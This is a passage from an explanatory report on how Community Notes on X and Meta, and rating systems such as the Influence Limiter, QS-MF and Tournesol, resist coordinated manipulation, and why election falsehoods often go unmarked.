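All of these safeguards still let attackers choose which notes to rate. Population sampling removes that choice by checking a note's score against ratings from people X asked to rate it.

Suppose X let only a random 1% of raters vote on each note. An operator who needs ten votes would then need about 1,000 accounts, since on average only ten of them could vote. In the cost formula, the number of accounts per vote rises from 1 to 100, and the price of publishing a note rises from $30.50 to 10 × ($300 + $0.05) = $3,000.50. With 1,000 accounts, the chance that at least ten could vote is still only slightly better than even, and the operator would need nearly 1,600 for a 95% chance.

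Restricting every vote in this way would leave most notes with very few ratings. X therefore lets everyone keep rating and also requests ratings from randomly chosen contributors. It calculates a second score from the requested ratings and blocks the note if the two scores differ by too much. Selvam and colleagues developed this safeguard in their research, and X deployed it before they published the attack. They argue that it makes attacks harder without excluding anyone or slowing the evaluation of notes.

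But the sample has to be large enough to be informative. If 80% of contributors would approve of a note and X has only five sampled ratings, there is about a one in four chance that three or fewer will approve. A strict comparison would block good notes by accident, and a lenient one would miss some manipulation. Sampled ratings are also scarce for many notes. When Laprevotte used them to check one group of 11,498 notes, only 635 had the three sampled ratings he required.

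The safeguard also works in only one direction. As Selvam and colleagues describe it, a large difference between the scores prevents a note from being shown but doesn't restore one that hostile raters have voted down, even if the sampled raters liked it. X could in principle use the sample to protect such notes, including those in the British case, by ignoring a sudden drop in the overall score that doesn't appear in the sampled ratings. But X would need enough sampled ratings within hours of a note's publication.

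### What stronger defences would cost

Selvam and colleagues also consider several other ways to make an attack more expensive, and each has a price for honest users.

| Change | What it does to attackers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish less code and data | Makes it harder to predict how votes affect scores | Outsiders can no longer check the system |
| Stricter identity checks | Makes each account more expensive | Excludes some legitimate contributors |
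| Tests to prove that a rater is human | Makes each vote more expensive | Discourages honest raters and slows rating |
| A higher bar, or more ratings before publication | Increases the votes needed | Fewer good notes appear, and later |
| More than one viewpoint number per rater | Gives attackers more divisions to imitate | The model may bridge differences in tone or humour instead of politics |

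Selvam's team and Truong's team both used X's public code and ratings to find the weaknesses described here, and hiding either would not remove those weaknesses.

According to Laprevotte, X already waits 30 to 60 minutes after a note passes before showing it. The delay gives X time to collect more ratings, but people continue to see and share the post.

Raising the threshold makes bad notes harder to publish, but it also leaves good notes with a smaller margin, so it takes fewer hostile votes to hide them. The table doesn't show this drawback. Laprevotte's own proposal has the opposite effect. It would publish a note if the evidence from its raters is at least as strong as the evidence behind five notes that X has already published. The comparison covers support, opposition and the number of raters on each side, and the note must still pass after a hypothetical hostile vote of maximum weight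 is added.

If X used this rule alongside its existing model, one established account could hide 5.6% of published notes, down from 24.4%. But five accounts could get 17.7% of pending notes published, up from 4.0%. A stricter version lowers the 17.7% to 11.9%, but loses nearly half the additional notes and most of the time saved. The additional notes seem reasonably good, since 85.8% of sampled votes on them were "helpful", compared with 86.5% for notes that only X's system published.

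### Meta's version

Meta built its system from X's open-source algorithm, and in 2025 it asked its Oversight Board which countries should not get the system. Meta told the Board it had not detected any coordinated gaming of the system. Meta admits applicants gradually and at random from a waiting list, which makes it harder for a group to enter together, and it monitors contributors for suspicious behaviour. Accounts must be more than six months old and have a verified phone number or two-factor authentication.

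The Oversight Board was not convinced that this is enough. Its *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* cites the simulations by Truong and colleagues and points out that hostile raters can still remove a note in the two weeks after publication, while its status remains open. The Board also expects AI agents to make large numbers of accounts easier to create and run, which would reduce what Selvam and colleagues identify as the main burden on attackers. It recommends that Meta leave countries with a history of large-scale disinformation networks out of the expansion until data show that the safeguards work.

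## Weighting raters by their track record

Community Notes' rater filter either counts a person's ratings in full or ignores them. Other designs give each rater a weight anywhere in between. The Influence Limiter, an algorithm from 2007, gives more weight to raters whose past ratings helped predict what another user would think. Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization (QS-MF), a 2026 proposal for Community Notes, gives more weight to raters whose votes follow notes' helpfulness scores after it removes the effect of viewpoint. Tournesol, a public project in which volunteers rate YouTube videos, does not use past accuracy. It relies on email addresses and on users vouching for one another, and it limits how far anyone can move a score.

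### Earning influence by improving predictions

A recommender system uses other people's ratings to predict whether a user will like an item. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami describe their Influence Limiter, which protects such a system. It takes an item's ratings in the order they arrive and records how much each one changes the prediction. When the user later rates the item, raters who moved the prediction closer to the user's rating gain influence.

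Each rater has a reputation *R*, which starts close to zero. Suppose the current prediction is *p*, and a new rating taken at face value would change it to *q*. The Influence Limiter moves the prediction only part of the way:

new prediction = (1 − β) × p + β × q, where β is R or 1, whichever is smaller

After the user's verdict, it updates the rater's reputation:

new R = R + β × (error of p − error of q)

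The error can be the squared difference between the prediction and the user's verdict, which is 1 if the user likes the item and 0 if the user dislikes it. The starting reputation is *c*/*n*, where *n* is the number of fake accounts the designers want to withstand and *c* is the total damage they will accept.

Take *n* = 100 and *c* = 1, so a new account starts with a reputation of 0.01. Every item begins with a prediction of 0.5. If the user likes an item, an honest rating taken at face value would move the prediction to 0.9, which cuts the error from 0.25 to 0.01. The rater's reputation therefore grows by 24% with each item and passes 1 after 22 items. The rater then turns hostile and pushes bad items to 0.9, which raises the error from 0.25 to 0.81.

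| Rating | Influence (β) | Prediction after the rating | Reputation after the user's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, honest | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 11th, honest | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 21st, honest | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 23rd, false | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 24th, false | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 25th, false | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.11 |

A reputation can never fall below zero, because no single rating can lower it by more than β. An account's total damage therefore can't exceed the good it did earlier plus its starting reputation of 0.01. A hundred fake accounts can do at most 1 unit of net damage to this user's predictions, however they vote. Over every item they ever rate, that total equals the damage from one completely wrong prediction. If the attacker uses 1,000 accounts against a system designed for 100, the limit rises to 10 units.

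An attacker gains almost no reputation by copying earlier raters, because repeating their ratings barely changes the prediction.

### What the limit costs honest raters

In the example, an honest newcomer has little effect on the first ten or so items, however good their judgment. A system built to withstand 10,000 fake accounts, a hundred times as many, would start newcomers at an influence of 0.0001, and they would need to rate 43 items to reach full influence instead of 22. Resnick and Sami proved that the information the system discards from each honest rater grows in this way, with the logarithm of *n*/*c*.

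They also proved that no other algorithm can do fundamentally better. Some accounts that guess at random will look well informed for a while by luck, so a system that limits the damage from guessers must also hold back informed raters until they have rated enough items to stand out. To withstand an unlimited number of Sybil accounts, a recommender would have to ignore honest raters completely, which would make it useless, so the designers have to choose *n* in advance.

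The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each rating. In many recommenders a rating also changes how the system interprets later ratings, and an attacker who knows the algorithm could exploit that. Resnick and Sami left this problem open.

### The need for a later outcome

The update rule works only if someone eventually supplies a verdict to check raters against. A film site can wait for the user to watch the film and rate it, but Community Notes has only a note's status, which the raters themselves decide.

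The Influence Limiter also measures reputation separately for each user, or for each group of users who get identical recommendations. Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, points out that such guarantees require a person to get useful feedback from the same source many times. On a large shopping site, a buyer may never come across the same reviewer twice. Christiano's own protocol pools the whole community's experience, so two strangers can benefit from a long chain of mutual acquaintances. Its guarantee is weaker, but he proves that some loss is unavoidable, because honest users must collectively bear some for each dishonest user before they have enough evidence to identify that user.

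### Learning a weight for each Community Notes rater

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, do without an outside verdict. They change one term of the Community Notes formula, replacing the note's helpfulness score i_n with ρ_u · i_n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u · i_n + f_u · f_n

The new number ρ_u (rho) measures how strongly a rater's votes respond to a note's helpfulness. It can't be negative, and if it equals 1 for everyone, the formula is the same as before.

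To estimate ρ_u, the algorithm takes each of the person's ratings and subtracts the constant μ, the rater's leniency and the part that viewpoint explains. Call what remains *d*. The algorithm then compares *d* with the helpfulness scores of the notes the person rated:

ρ_u = (Σ d · i_n + λ) / (Σ i_n² + λ)

A negative result counts as zero. The penalty λ, which is about 2.2 in the paper's data, keeps ρ_u near 1 until there is enough evidence to move it.

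Suppose someone has rated 50 notes, half of which have a helpfulness score of 0.3 and half −0.3. If they vote purely along party lines, viewpoint explains every rating, so *d* is always zero and ρ_u falls to 0.33. For a rater whose *d* matches the helpfulness scores exactly, ρ_u stays at 1, and for one who responds twice as strongly, it rises to 1.67. A partisan who also notices quality keeps their weight, because their *d* still varies with the scores.

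These weights then affect each note's helpfulness score, which is Σ ρ_u · *d* / Σ ρ_u² if we leave out the penalty and hold viewpoints fixed. If ten raters with a weight ρ_u of 1 each have a *d* of 0.4, the score is 0.40. Adding five hostile raters, each with a *d* of −0.5, lowers the score to 0.10 in the existing model, which weights everyone equally, but only to 0.24 if the hostile raters have a weight of 0.5.

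Goyal and colleagues show that it would backfire here to give more weight to raters whose ratings the model predicts most accurately, which is statisticians' more familiar remedy for unreliable observers. Strict partisans are easy to predict, and so is anyone who calls every note helpful. On X's data, this method gave raters more weight the more extreme their viewpoint was. Thoughtful people whose opinions don't fit on a single axis would get less weight because the model predicts their ratings badly.

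### Tests on 45 million ratings

The researchers used X's public ratings of notes on political posts from May to October 2024, the six months before the US presidential election. After dropping raters and notes with ten ratings or fewer, they had about 45 million ratings from 412,381 people on 365,431 notes.

One study tested whether responsiveness to quality is a lasting trait by splitting each person's ratings randomly into two halves and estimating the trait from each half. Among people with at least 500 ratings, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.89. Among those with 20 to 50, the correlation was only 0.33, so a weight based on a short record is largely noise.

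The main test measured how quickly each model settles on a score. QS-MF needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the existing formula to reach the same accuracy, such as about 30 ratings instead of 40, or about 96 instead of 160. That could shorten the long wait before notes appear, although the test covered only notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings.

Real notes have no agreed true score, so Goyal and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing each model's early estimate with the same model's later one. A model that quickly converged on wrong scores would also do well on this test. They therefore ran a simulation with known true scores, keeping the real pattern of who had rated which notes. With 30% bad raters, QS-MF's squared error was 26% lower than the existing formula's, and with none it was 6% lower. But the simulated bad raters voted by viewpoint, at random or always the same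 way, which are the behaviours ρ_u is designed to detect.

The baseline was also the scoring formula alone, fitted to everyone in the data. X's real system already drops raters with poor records, so it would probably gain less from the change.

For the attack test, the researchers formed 100 groups of real raters who had firm viewpoints and at least 50 past ratings. Each group voted down highly rated notes from the other side. A group of 10 attacked 10 notes, a group of 20 attacked 20, and so on. The paper reports how much less the attacked scores moved under QS-MF, measured by squared displacement. Squaring exaggerates the improvement, so the last column of the table converts the reported reductions to ordinary distance.

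| Raters per group (and notes attacked) | Reduction in squared displacement | Reduction in typical displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.2% | 4% |
| 20 | 28.9% | 16% |
| 40 | 38.8% | 22% |
| 80 | 31.4% | 17% |

These gains against raters who already had a record are modest. QS-MF was much better at detecting raters who always behaved badly. When the researchers replaced the entire histories of 1,000 raters with partisan, random or constant votes, those raters' average weight fell to 0.48, while honest raters stayed at 1.00.

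### How Tournesol decides whom to trust

Tournesol's volunteers compare two videos, marking on a 21-point scale which one they would recommend more widely. *Tournesol* (2021), an early description of the project, explains that the site uses the resulting scores to make recommendations and also shows them on YouTube through a browser extension. At that time, the site's algorithm used only verified contributors' ratings.

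Since September 2023 the site has used a pipeline that also gives some weight to everyone else. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes this pipeline, which starts from email addresses. Someone who confirms an address at a domain where it is hard to open many accounts, such as the World Health Organization's who.int, gets a trust score of 1. Someone with an address from a free service such as Proton Mail gets no trust from it, because anyone can open dozens.

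Other people gain trust when existing users vouch for them:

trust = starting trust + 0.8 × Σ (voucher's trust / (5 + number of people the voucher vouches for))

The sum covers everyone who has vouched for the person and is capped at 1. A fully trusted user who vouches for only one person gives them 0.8 / 6, or about 0.13, so a newcomer needs vouches from eight such users to reach full trust. The 5 in the formula is there to encourage vouching. With it, a second vouch lowers the value of the first from 0.13 to 0.11 instead of halving it.

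If a fully trusted user vouches for 100 fake accounts, the fakes share less than 0.8 units of trust. They can vouch for further fakes, but each step passes on at most 80% of the trust from the previous step. Since 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 and so on adds up to 4, one corrupt user can't create more than four votes' worth of trust, no matter how many accounts they open.

Tournesol's users asked for people without trust to have some say too. For each video, the pipeline adds up the trust of everyone who rated it, takes 10% of the total and adds 2, and the untrusted raters share that many votes. If 30 fully trusted people have publicly rated a video, the untrusted raters share up to 5 votes. Four of them would get a full vote each, 100 would get 0.05 each, and 1,000 would get 0.005 each.

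### A median that one voter cannot capture

Limiting weights is not enough, because most videos have few ratings. Tournesol had about 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos when Hoang and colleagues described it, so the average video had appeared in about 11. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Sparse Voting* that one malicious voter can give any score to an item that no honest person has rated, whether ratings are combined by mean or median.

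Their solution is to choose the score *z* that minimises

z² / (2L) + Σ w_u · |z − x_u|

Here x_u is the score that user *u* gives the video and w_u is that user's voting weight. The sum alone would give an ordinary weighted median. The first term pulls the score towards zero, and *L* sets the strength of that pull. At the minimum, *z* / *L* equals the weight of the voters above *z* minus the weight of those below it, so one full vote can move the score by at most *L*.

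Tournesol sets *L* at 0.1. If a single attacker with a full vote gives an otherwise unrated video a score of 10, the ordinary median is 10 and the regularized median is 0.1. With no trusted raters, a large group of untrusted accounts has a combined weight of 2 and can raise the score to 0.2, which appears as about 20 on the site's public scale of −100 to 100.

The same pull also limits the effect of honest ratings. If eight fully trusted people all give a video a score of 1, the formula produces 0.8, and it takes ten such people to reach 1. In simulations by Hoang and colleagues, a smaller *L* gave better results when many users were untrustworthy, and a larger one when most were honest.

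Tournesol aims for roughly the 20th percentile of voters' scores, weighted by voting power, rather than the median. This favours videos with broad support over those that half the community loves and half hates. Hoang and colleagues compare this with Community Notes, which gives a minority similar power to block. If three quarters of voters scored a video at 1 and a quarter at −1, it would get −1, ignoring the pull towards zero.

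### Building a good record and spending it

An attacker can rate honestly until an account has a strong reputation, then use it against a single target. The Influence Limiter restricts this by preventing an account from harming predictions by more than it has already improved them, plus a small starting allowance. But this guarantee covers total error across all items and treats every item as equally important. An attacker could predict 22 obscure films correctly and then mislead the user about the one film that someone is paying to promote, without making the system's total error any worse.

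*DSybil*, by Yu, Shi and colleagues, aims to limit the reputation attackers can gain. It recommends items that are either good or bad, such as news stories, and, like the Influence Limiter, relies on the user's own later verdicts to learn which voters to trust. When the voters it already trusts help enough in finding good items, it stops raising its trust in anyone, including honest voters, so a Sybil account gains nothing by merely agreeing with trusted voters. In experiments based on a year of votes from the news site Digg, about 12% of recommendations were bad even when each story had up to 10 billion Sybil votes and an average of 1,239 honest ones. The figure dropped to 4% if the user had used the system for a month before the attack.

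QS-MF reacts more slowly. Suppose the rater with 50 notes and a weight of 1 now votes against one good note, with a *d* of −0.6. Their weight falls to 0.96, and would fall to 0.64 after ten such votes. This may be why QS-MF gave so little protection against the groups of ten, whose members each cast only ten hostile votes in addition to their real rating history.

Goyal and colleagues accept that an attacker could build up a reputation and exploit it. They reply that the most common attacks are cruder, and that partisan blocs, random voting and constant votes make ρ_u collapse. They also suggest giving recent behaviour more weight. That would punish an attacker sooner after the first hostile votes, but it would not weaken those votes, and the attacker may not need the account again. An attacker could also skip the period of honest voting by buying an established account.

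A large enough group can also shift the helpfulness scores themselves, so that its members appear to rate by quality and honest raters do not. This happened to X's rater filter in the suppression simulations.

Tournesol doesn't base trust on past ratings, so an attacker can't earn it by building a good record. They have to obtain a trusted email address or persuade people to vouch for them. However, a trusted user who starts voting dishonestly keeps that trust, and only the limit on each vote contains the damage.

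### Rewarding conformity

QS-MF compares raters with a consensus, as X's rater filter does, so it too could reward conformity. Goyal and colleagues answer that the method accounts for political disagreement through viewpoint rather than penalising it. Their figures support this for the main political divide. The average weight was 0.98 on one side and 1.01 on the other, and raters with extreme viewpoints tended to have only slightly lower weights.

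Penalizing other kinds of disagreement is harder to defend. The paper argues that an expert who spots a flaw most raters miss will have a high ρ_u once later ratings vindicate them, provided the note's score eventually moves towards the expert's view. That may well happen with a false statistic that journalists soon expose. But on a technical question that few raters look into, other raters may never change their minds, and the expert then loses weight for being right. Repeating the analysis with two viewpoint numbers per rater preserved most of the reduction in ratings needed, but that doesn't show whether the model weights such experts fairly.

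The Influence Limiter handles the lone expert better. A rater gains most by disagreeing with earlier raters and moving a wrong prediction towards the truth. The system can reward dissent only because it can check raters against the user's own verdict. X could partly substitute for that verdict by scoring raters against the random samples it already collects for some notes, though the sampled raters might share the crowd's mistakes.

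### Whether unequal votes are fair

Goyal and colleagues defend unequal weights by arguing that Community Notes gathers information and is not an election. Weather forecasters rely more on accurate instruments, and researchers who combine judgments routinely weight people by accuracy. The inequality is also fairly small in their results. A rater at the 99th percentile has a weight of 1.45, about three times the 0.48 of a rater at the 1st percentile.

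The argument for weighting raters by their track record is sound when a question has a correct answer, such as whether a video is two years old, but less convincing when people are expressing a preference. Tournesol's users judge which videos deserve a wider audience, and two well-informed people can disagree about that without either being wrong. Tournesol doesn't weight raters by how much they agree with others, but it does favour people who have an email address at a recognised institution, or friends with one. Someone with neither may have very little voting weight for years, however carefully they rate.

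Tournesol also halves the weight of ratings that users keep private, because outsiders can't check them for manipulation. Hoang and colleagues offer privacy for people who risk retaliation for their ratings, such as someone who recommends a video that criticises their government or employer. People who keep a rating private for their safety therefore lose half its weight.

### Where newcomers should start

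QS-MF starts every rater at full weight and reduces that weight only when the evidence is unfavourable. Goyal and colleagues mention the alternative of starting at zero, which means removing λ from the numerator in their formula. They expect this to resist manipulation better but to slow scoring, especially early in a note's life. The table applies both versions to raters like those in the earlier example, whose notes all have helpfulness scores of 0.3 or −0.3.

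| Rater | Starting weight | After 10 notes | After 50 notes | After 500 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows quality | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Follows quality | 0 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Ignores quality | 1 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Ignores quality | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Starting raters at zero would give a majority of honest Community Notes contributors much less than a full vote, since about 58% of the raters in the 2024 data had fewer than 50 ratings. Notes would then need more ratings to reach a reliable score, which could use up the time that QS-MF saves.

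If new accounts start at full weight, an attacker can cast ten votes with one by the time its weight falls to 0.71, then abandon it and open another. The right starting weight therefore depends on how hard it is to get a new account. X requires a phone number and an account at least six months old, which makes disposable accounts hard enough to get that full weight is defensible. A site where anyone can register in seconds would have to start new raters near zero.

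Tournesol's shared allowance is a compromise between the two. The first few untrusted raters of a video get a full vote each, and their votes shrink only when many more untrusted raters join. But honest newcomers share the allowance with attackers, so although fake accounts can't take over the score, they can remove nearly all of the newcomers' influence on it. For example, if four newcomers have rated a video alongside 30 trusted users and 996 fake accounts then join in, each newcomer's vote drops from 1 to 0.005.

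## Election claims that Community Notes leaves unmarked

Community Notes can leave a false post uncorrected even when nobody is trying to manipulate the system, because on some subjects one side rejects a correction however good its evidence is.

After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, a few months before the US midterms, a rumour spread that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. The newsletter Agents of Influence traced it to a screenshot of the Associated Press's automated feed. The feed had loaded new totals for one group of candidates and, a minute later, for the group that included Pratt, and somebody took the screenshot in between. Across the two updates Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. A federal prosecutor in the Trump administration checked the county's records and called the claim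 false.

Contributors wrote 60 notes on 29 posts that repeated the claim and had about 25 million views between them. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, and eight argued that it was true. X had published none of the 60 when the newsletter downloaded the data on 10 June. The notes had enough ratings, but NoteTracker, a dashboard from Toronto Metropolitan University, classed nearly all of them as deadlocked. One note later passed, on a sarcastic post that quoted other posts, but the quoted posts stayed unmarked.

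Some of the hostile raters may have been organised, but the formula would give the same result if they were all sincere. Suppose equal numbers of raters at +0.5 and −0.5 judge an accurate note, and 95% of one side but only 30% of the other call it helpful. Average approval is 62.5%, and subtracting the baseline of 0.34 leaves a helpfulness score of at most 0.29. More ratings in the same proportions will not raise it to the required 0.40. Even if one side approves unanimously, about half of the other side must also approve.

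### What NewsGuard counted

NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, checked whether posts on X that spread false claims about the midterms carried notes. It published the result on 21 October, 13 days before the vote. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the posts had no note and only 13 had one. One of the false posts said that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. X's owner, Elon Musk, had promoted at least four of the false claims, and none of those posts had a note.

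EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) points out that the news agency AFP reported the 93.1% figure for unflagged posts without giving a sample size, dates or method of calculation. Thirteen flagged posts and an unflagged share of 93.1% imply a sample of about 188 posts. NewsGuard called the figure a share of "false claims", but it is a share of posts. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026), NewsGuard's election tracker followed 27 separate claims, and posts spreading 23 of them went unflagged. Counted by claim, the unflagged share is 85%.

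The finding does show that people saw these posts without a correction. It doesn't show that bridging was the reason, because a note can be missing for several others:

- Nobody wrote one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, found that contributors had proposed a note for only 12.5% of the posts on which X users had requested one.
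- Too few people rated it. X's own Community Notes team reports that 54% of undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings, which is effectively the minimum for publication (Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*).
- X published it and then withdrew it as new ratings came in, some of them perhaps from an organised group.

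X publishes its notes and ratings, so someone with NewsGuard's list of posts could count how many fall into each category. The Los Angeles notes were deadlocked, but they concern a single rumour.

Deleted posts could also distort the count, since people often delete a post once a note appears on it. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, 33.4% of posts with a published note were gone by the time they looked, compared with 15.1% of posts whose notes X had not published. If NewsGuard's sample lost posts at the same rates, the true share without a note would be about 91%, so deletions would make little difference.

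Surveys from the 2024 election found more notes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, reported that accurate notes were missing from 209 of 283 misleading election posts, or 74% (Fortune (2024)). In a sample from Election Day, Indicator found a published note on 29% of fact-checkable tweets. Indicator drew its sample from notes that contributors had already proposed, which leaves out every false post that nobody tried to correct, so a comparison with its figure does not show that the system has since got worse.

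### Meta's notes in the same election

The midterms were the first nationwide US vote since Meta replaced its professional fact-checkers with community notes. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians*, a review of the program for Indicator, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that Meta had published on Facebook, Instagram and Threads between 4 October and 3 November. He used an AI model to identify the notes about US politics, and it found 1,669, about a quarter. He checked 5% of the model's decisions by hand and agreed with 90% of those.

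Some of these notes corrected false posts by politicians, which Meta's fact-checkers had not been allowed to flag. But many added unnecessary context or opinions instead of checking facts. Bridging may encourage such notes, because neither side has a reason to object to a harmless remark.

Mantzarlis's count can't be compared with NewsGuard's because he started from published notes and NewsGuard started from false posts. His figures therefore do not show how many false posts on Meta's platforms went unmarked. Meta releases only the notes that pass, although the Oversight Board says the company promised to publish data comparable to X's.

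### How many notes appear, and when

Contributors wrote 857,256 notes on X between November 2025 and August 2026, and X published 91,670 of them (10.7%), according to Laprevotte. He cites 6% for Meta.

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between December 2022 and June 2024 and found that 30.2% later disappeared. Notes on political and health posts were more likely to disappear. Once a note is displayed, it receives many new ratings, and the new raters are more divided than the earlier ones. Those who have usually voted like the note's author tend to support it, while those who have usually voted the other way tend to oppose it. A note that had support from both sides when only contributors could see it can therefore lose one side's support after it becomes public.

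Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that half of the notes X published between January and March 2025 appeared within 15 hours and 17 minutes of the original post. The median time from a note's submission to its publication was 4 hours and 47 minutes, so most of the delay seems to come before there is a note to rate. AI note writers can shorten that part. In *Community Notes Across Platforms*, Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) cite a longer median of 18.1 hours from post to note, while a post typically gets half of its reposts within 6.25 hours.

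Reusing notes would save time when the same claim keeps coming back, as it did in the 29 Los Angeles posts. X already does this for posts that share an image or video. Arora and colleagues built a program that matches notes to posts by their text, and tested it by applying X's notes to posts on Bluesky, another social network. About 73% of its matches were correct, so people would still need to check them. Reuse also requires that a note on the claim has already passed.

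### Election notes pass less often

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all the notes contributors wrote from a month before each vote to a week after it.

| Election | Election notes published | All notes published |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

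By contrast, X published 39% of notes that reported scams, frauds and impersonation. Posts by politically divisive accounts received very few published notes. Among posts with a proposed note, 3% of Musk's and less than 0.1% of those from Kamala Harris's campaign account ended up with a published one.

The two researchers conclude that Community Notes undermoderates polarizing content by design. They argue that the formula publishes notes both camps accept, and that the camps are least likely to agree on a note during an election, whether or not it is true. X therefore controls how much goes unmarked, because it sets the publication threshold and the penalties in the formula.

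The table alone doesn't establish this, because nobody judged whether the rejected election notes were accurate. Campaigns also attract bad notes, and the filter is supposed to stop partisan point-scoring. But better evidence gave only limited help. Of the US notes that cited a professional fact-check, 21.3% passed and the rest stayed hidden. The pass rate was 26.9% when the note's author had a right-leaning viewpoint score and 17.6% when the author had a left-leaning one, perhaps because a fact-check is more persuasive from someone whose side usually distrusts fact-checkers.

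### One line for thirteen countries

Twitter developed the formula in the United States, where left and right explain most political disputes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings to test whether a single viewpoint score makes sense elsewhere. To measure people's politics independently of the ratings, they looked at which members of parliament X users followed and built a map that places people who follow the same politicians close together. They then used an expert survey of political parties to mark two directions on the map, one from left to right and one from trust in elites and institutions to hostility towards them.

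They then measured how well the position of a post's author predicts whether the note on that post has a positive or negative viewpoint score, using AUC, the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. With position measured along the main line of division in each country's map, the AUC averaged 0.81 across the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Spain, France, Brazil, Canada, Germany, Argentina, Israel, Australia, Poland and Mexico. It ranged from 0.73 in Israel to 0.85 in Poland.

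In the United States, the viewpoint score is close to a left–right scale. About 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and about 95% of notes on posts by Democrats fell on the other. In Japan and Brazil, the score also reflects attitudes to elites. Impressively, the formula identified the main political divide in each place from ratings alone, without information about parties or countries.

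But this test only checks what the line corresponds to, so it can't reveal the disputes that the line leaves out. Suppose a country has a radical party on the left and another on the right, both hostile to the establishment, and two centrist parties that defend it. X's line runs from left to right, and 50 people from each side rate a note accusing the election office of hiding ballots. On each side, 40 support the radical party and approve the note, while 10 support the centrists and reject it. The note has 80% approval on both sides. With X's current penalties it scores about 0.42, enough to pass, even though every centrist rejected it. An accurate note defending the office would get 20% approval from each side and fail.

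When raters divide in a way that the single viewpoint number doesn't capture, bridging therefore becomes a vote count, and the larger camp wins. A second viewpoint number would let the formula account for this split, but it would also give the centrists their own veto, so even fewer election notes would pass.

### The argument for restraint

Supporters of bridging can reply that people trust notes because X holds back those that only one side believes. If X published corrections over the objections of most conservatives, or most liberals, those users might stop believing notes about scams and faked videos too. Twitter ran into this problem earlier, when it labelled false election claims itself. Agents of Influence supports continued professional fact-checking but concedes that many people dismissed the fact-checkers as biased.

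A study in *Nature Communications*, summarised by EconoTimes, covered posts from October 2022 to June 2024 and found that displaying a note cut a post's later spread by 61.2% on average. The researchers estimated that notes reduced total engagement by 14.9% across the system, whereas earlier research had found no substantial effect across the platform. The effect was weaker on political posts, so election claims, which are less likely to get a note, are also less affected by one.

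The link between restraint and trust is plausible but largely untested. Miller and colleagues cite research in which people trusted Community Notes more than generic misinformation labels. The notes explained what was wrong with a post and the labels did not, so the explanation could account for the difference. A proper test would randomly vary the publication threshold and measure whether people who saw more disputed notes came to trust all notes less.

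Readers also can't tell a post that nobody has checked from one on which dozens of accurate notes are deadlocked. Professional fact-checkers could cover some of these cases, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti think the two systems may complement each other. But fact-checkers have delays too. Laprevotte cites a study of the 2022 midterms in which the median fact-check came out four days after the false story first appeared. Meta nevertheless took a step towards replacing fact-checkers in more countries in September 2026, when it began testing its notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America.

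### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte's precedent rule is meant to publish more notes while still requiring support from both sides. It is based on the observation that X's threshold depends on how many ratings a note has as well as on the note's quality. The penalty in effect adds nine zero ratings, which matter a great deal when a note has few real ratings. If its raters are of average leniency and balanced between the two sides, a note with 20 ratings needs about 92% approval to pass, while one with 200 needs about 76%.

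Many good notes never get the extra ratings they need to pass. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that met all the main model's conditions except the helpfulness threshold. A third of them would eventually pass that threshold if future raters judged them as the first raters did. But 44% of the older notes in that third received no ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

His rule describes each note by four numbers for each side of the viewpoint scale: the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters with strong viewpoints. It measures support and opposition against each rater's usual generosity, so a "helpful" from someone who says it about everything counts for little. A new note beats an old one if it has at least as much of everything on both sides and no more opposition on either. The rule publishes a note if it meets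 four conditions:

1. It beats at least five notes that X has already published.
2. No note that X has labelled "not helpful" has evidence as strong.
3. Its total support is worth at least about eight typical ratings.
4. It would still qualify after one more hostile vote of maximum weight on either side.

Suppose a published note had support of 4 on the left and 3 on the right, with opposition of 1 on each side. A new note with support of 6 on the left and 4 on the right, and opposition of 0.5 on each side, beats it if enough people rated the new note. A note with support of 30 on the left and 2 on the right does not, because high support on the left can't make up for low support on the right.

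Laprevotte replayed the 857,256 notes in the order in which contributors wrote them, using notes from before November 2025 as precedents. The rule published 75.4% of the notes that X had published and 35,945 that X had not. If X kept its own system and added these, the share of notes it publishes would rise from 10.7% to 14.9%. For notes that both systems published, the rule published them a median of 0.9 hours sooner, even after he allowed for X's processing delays.

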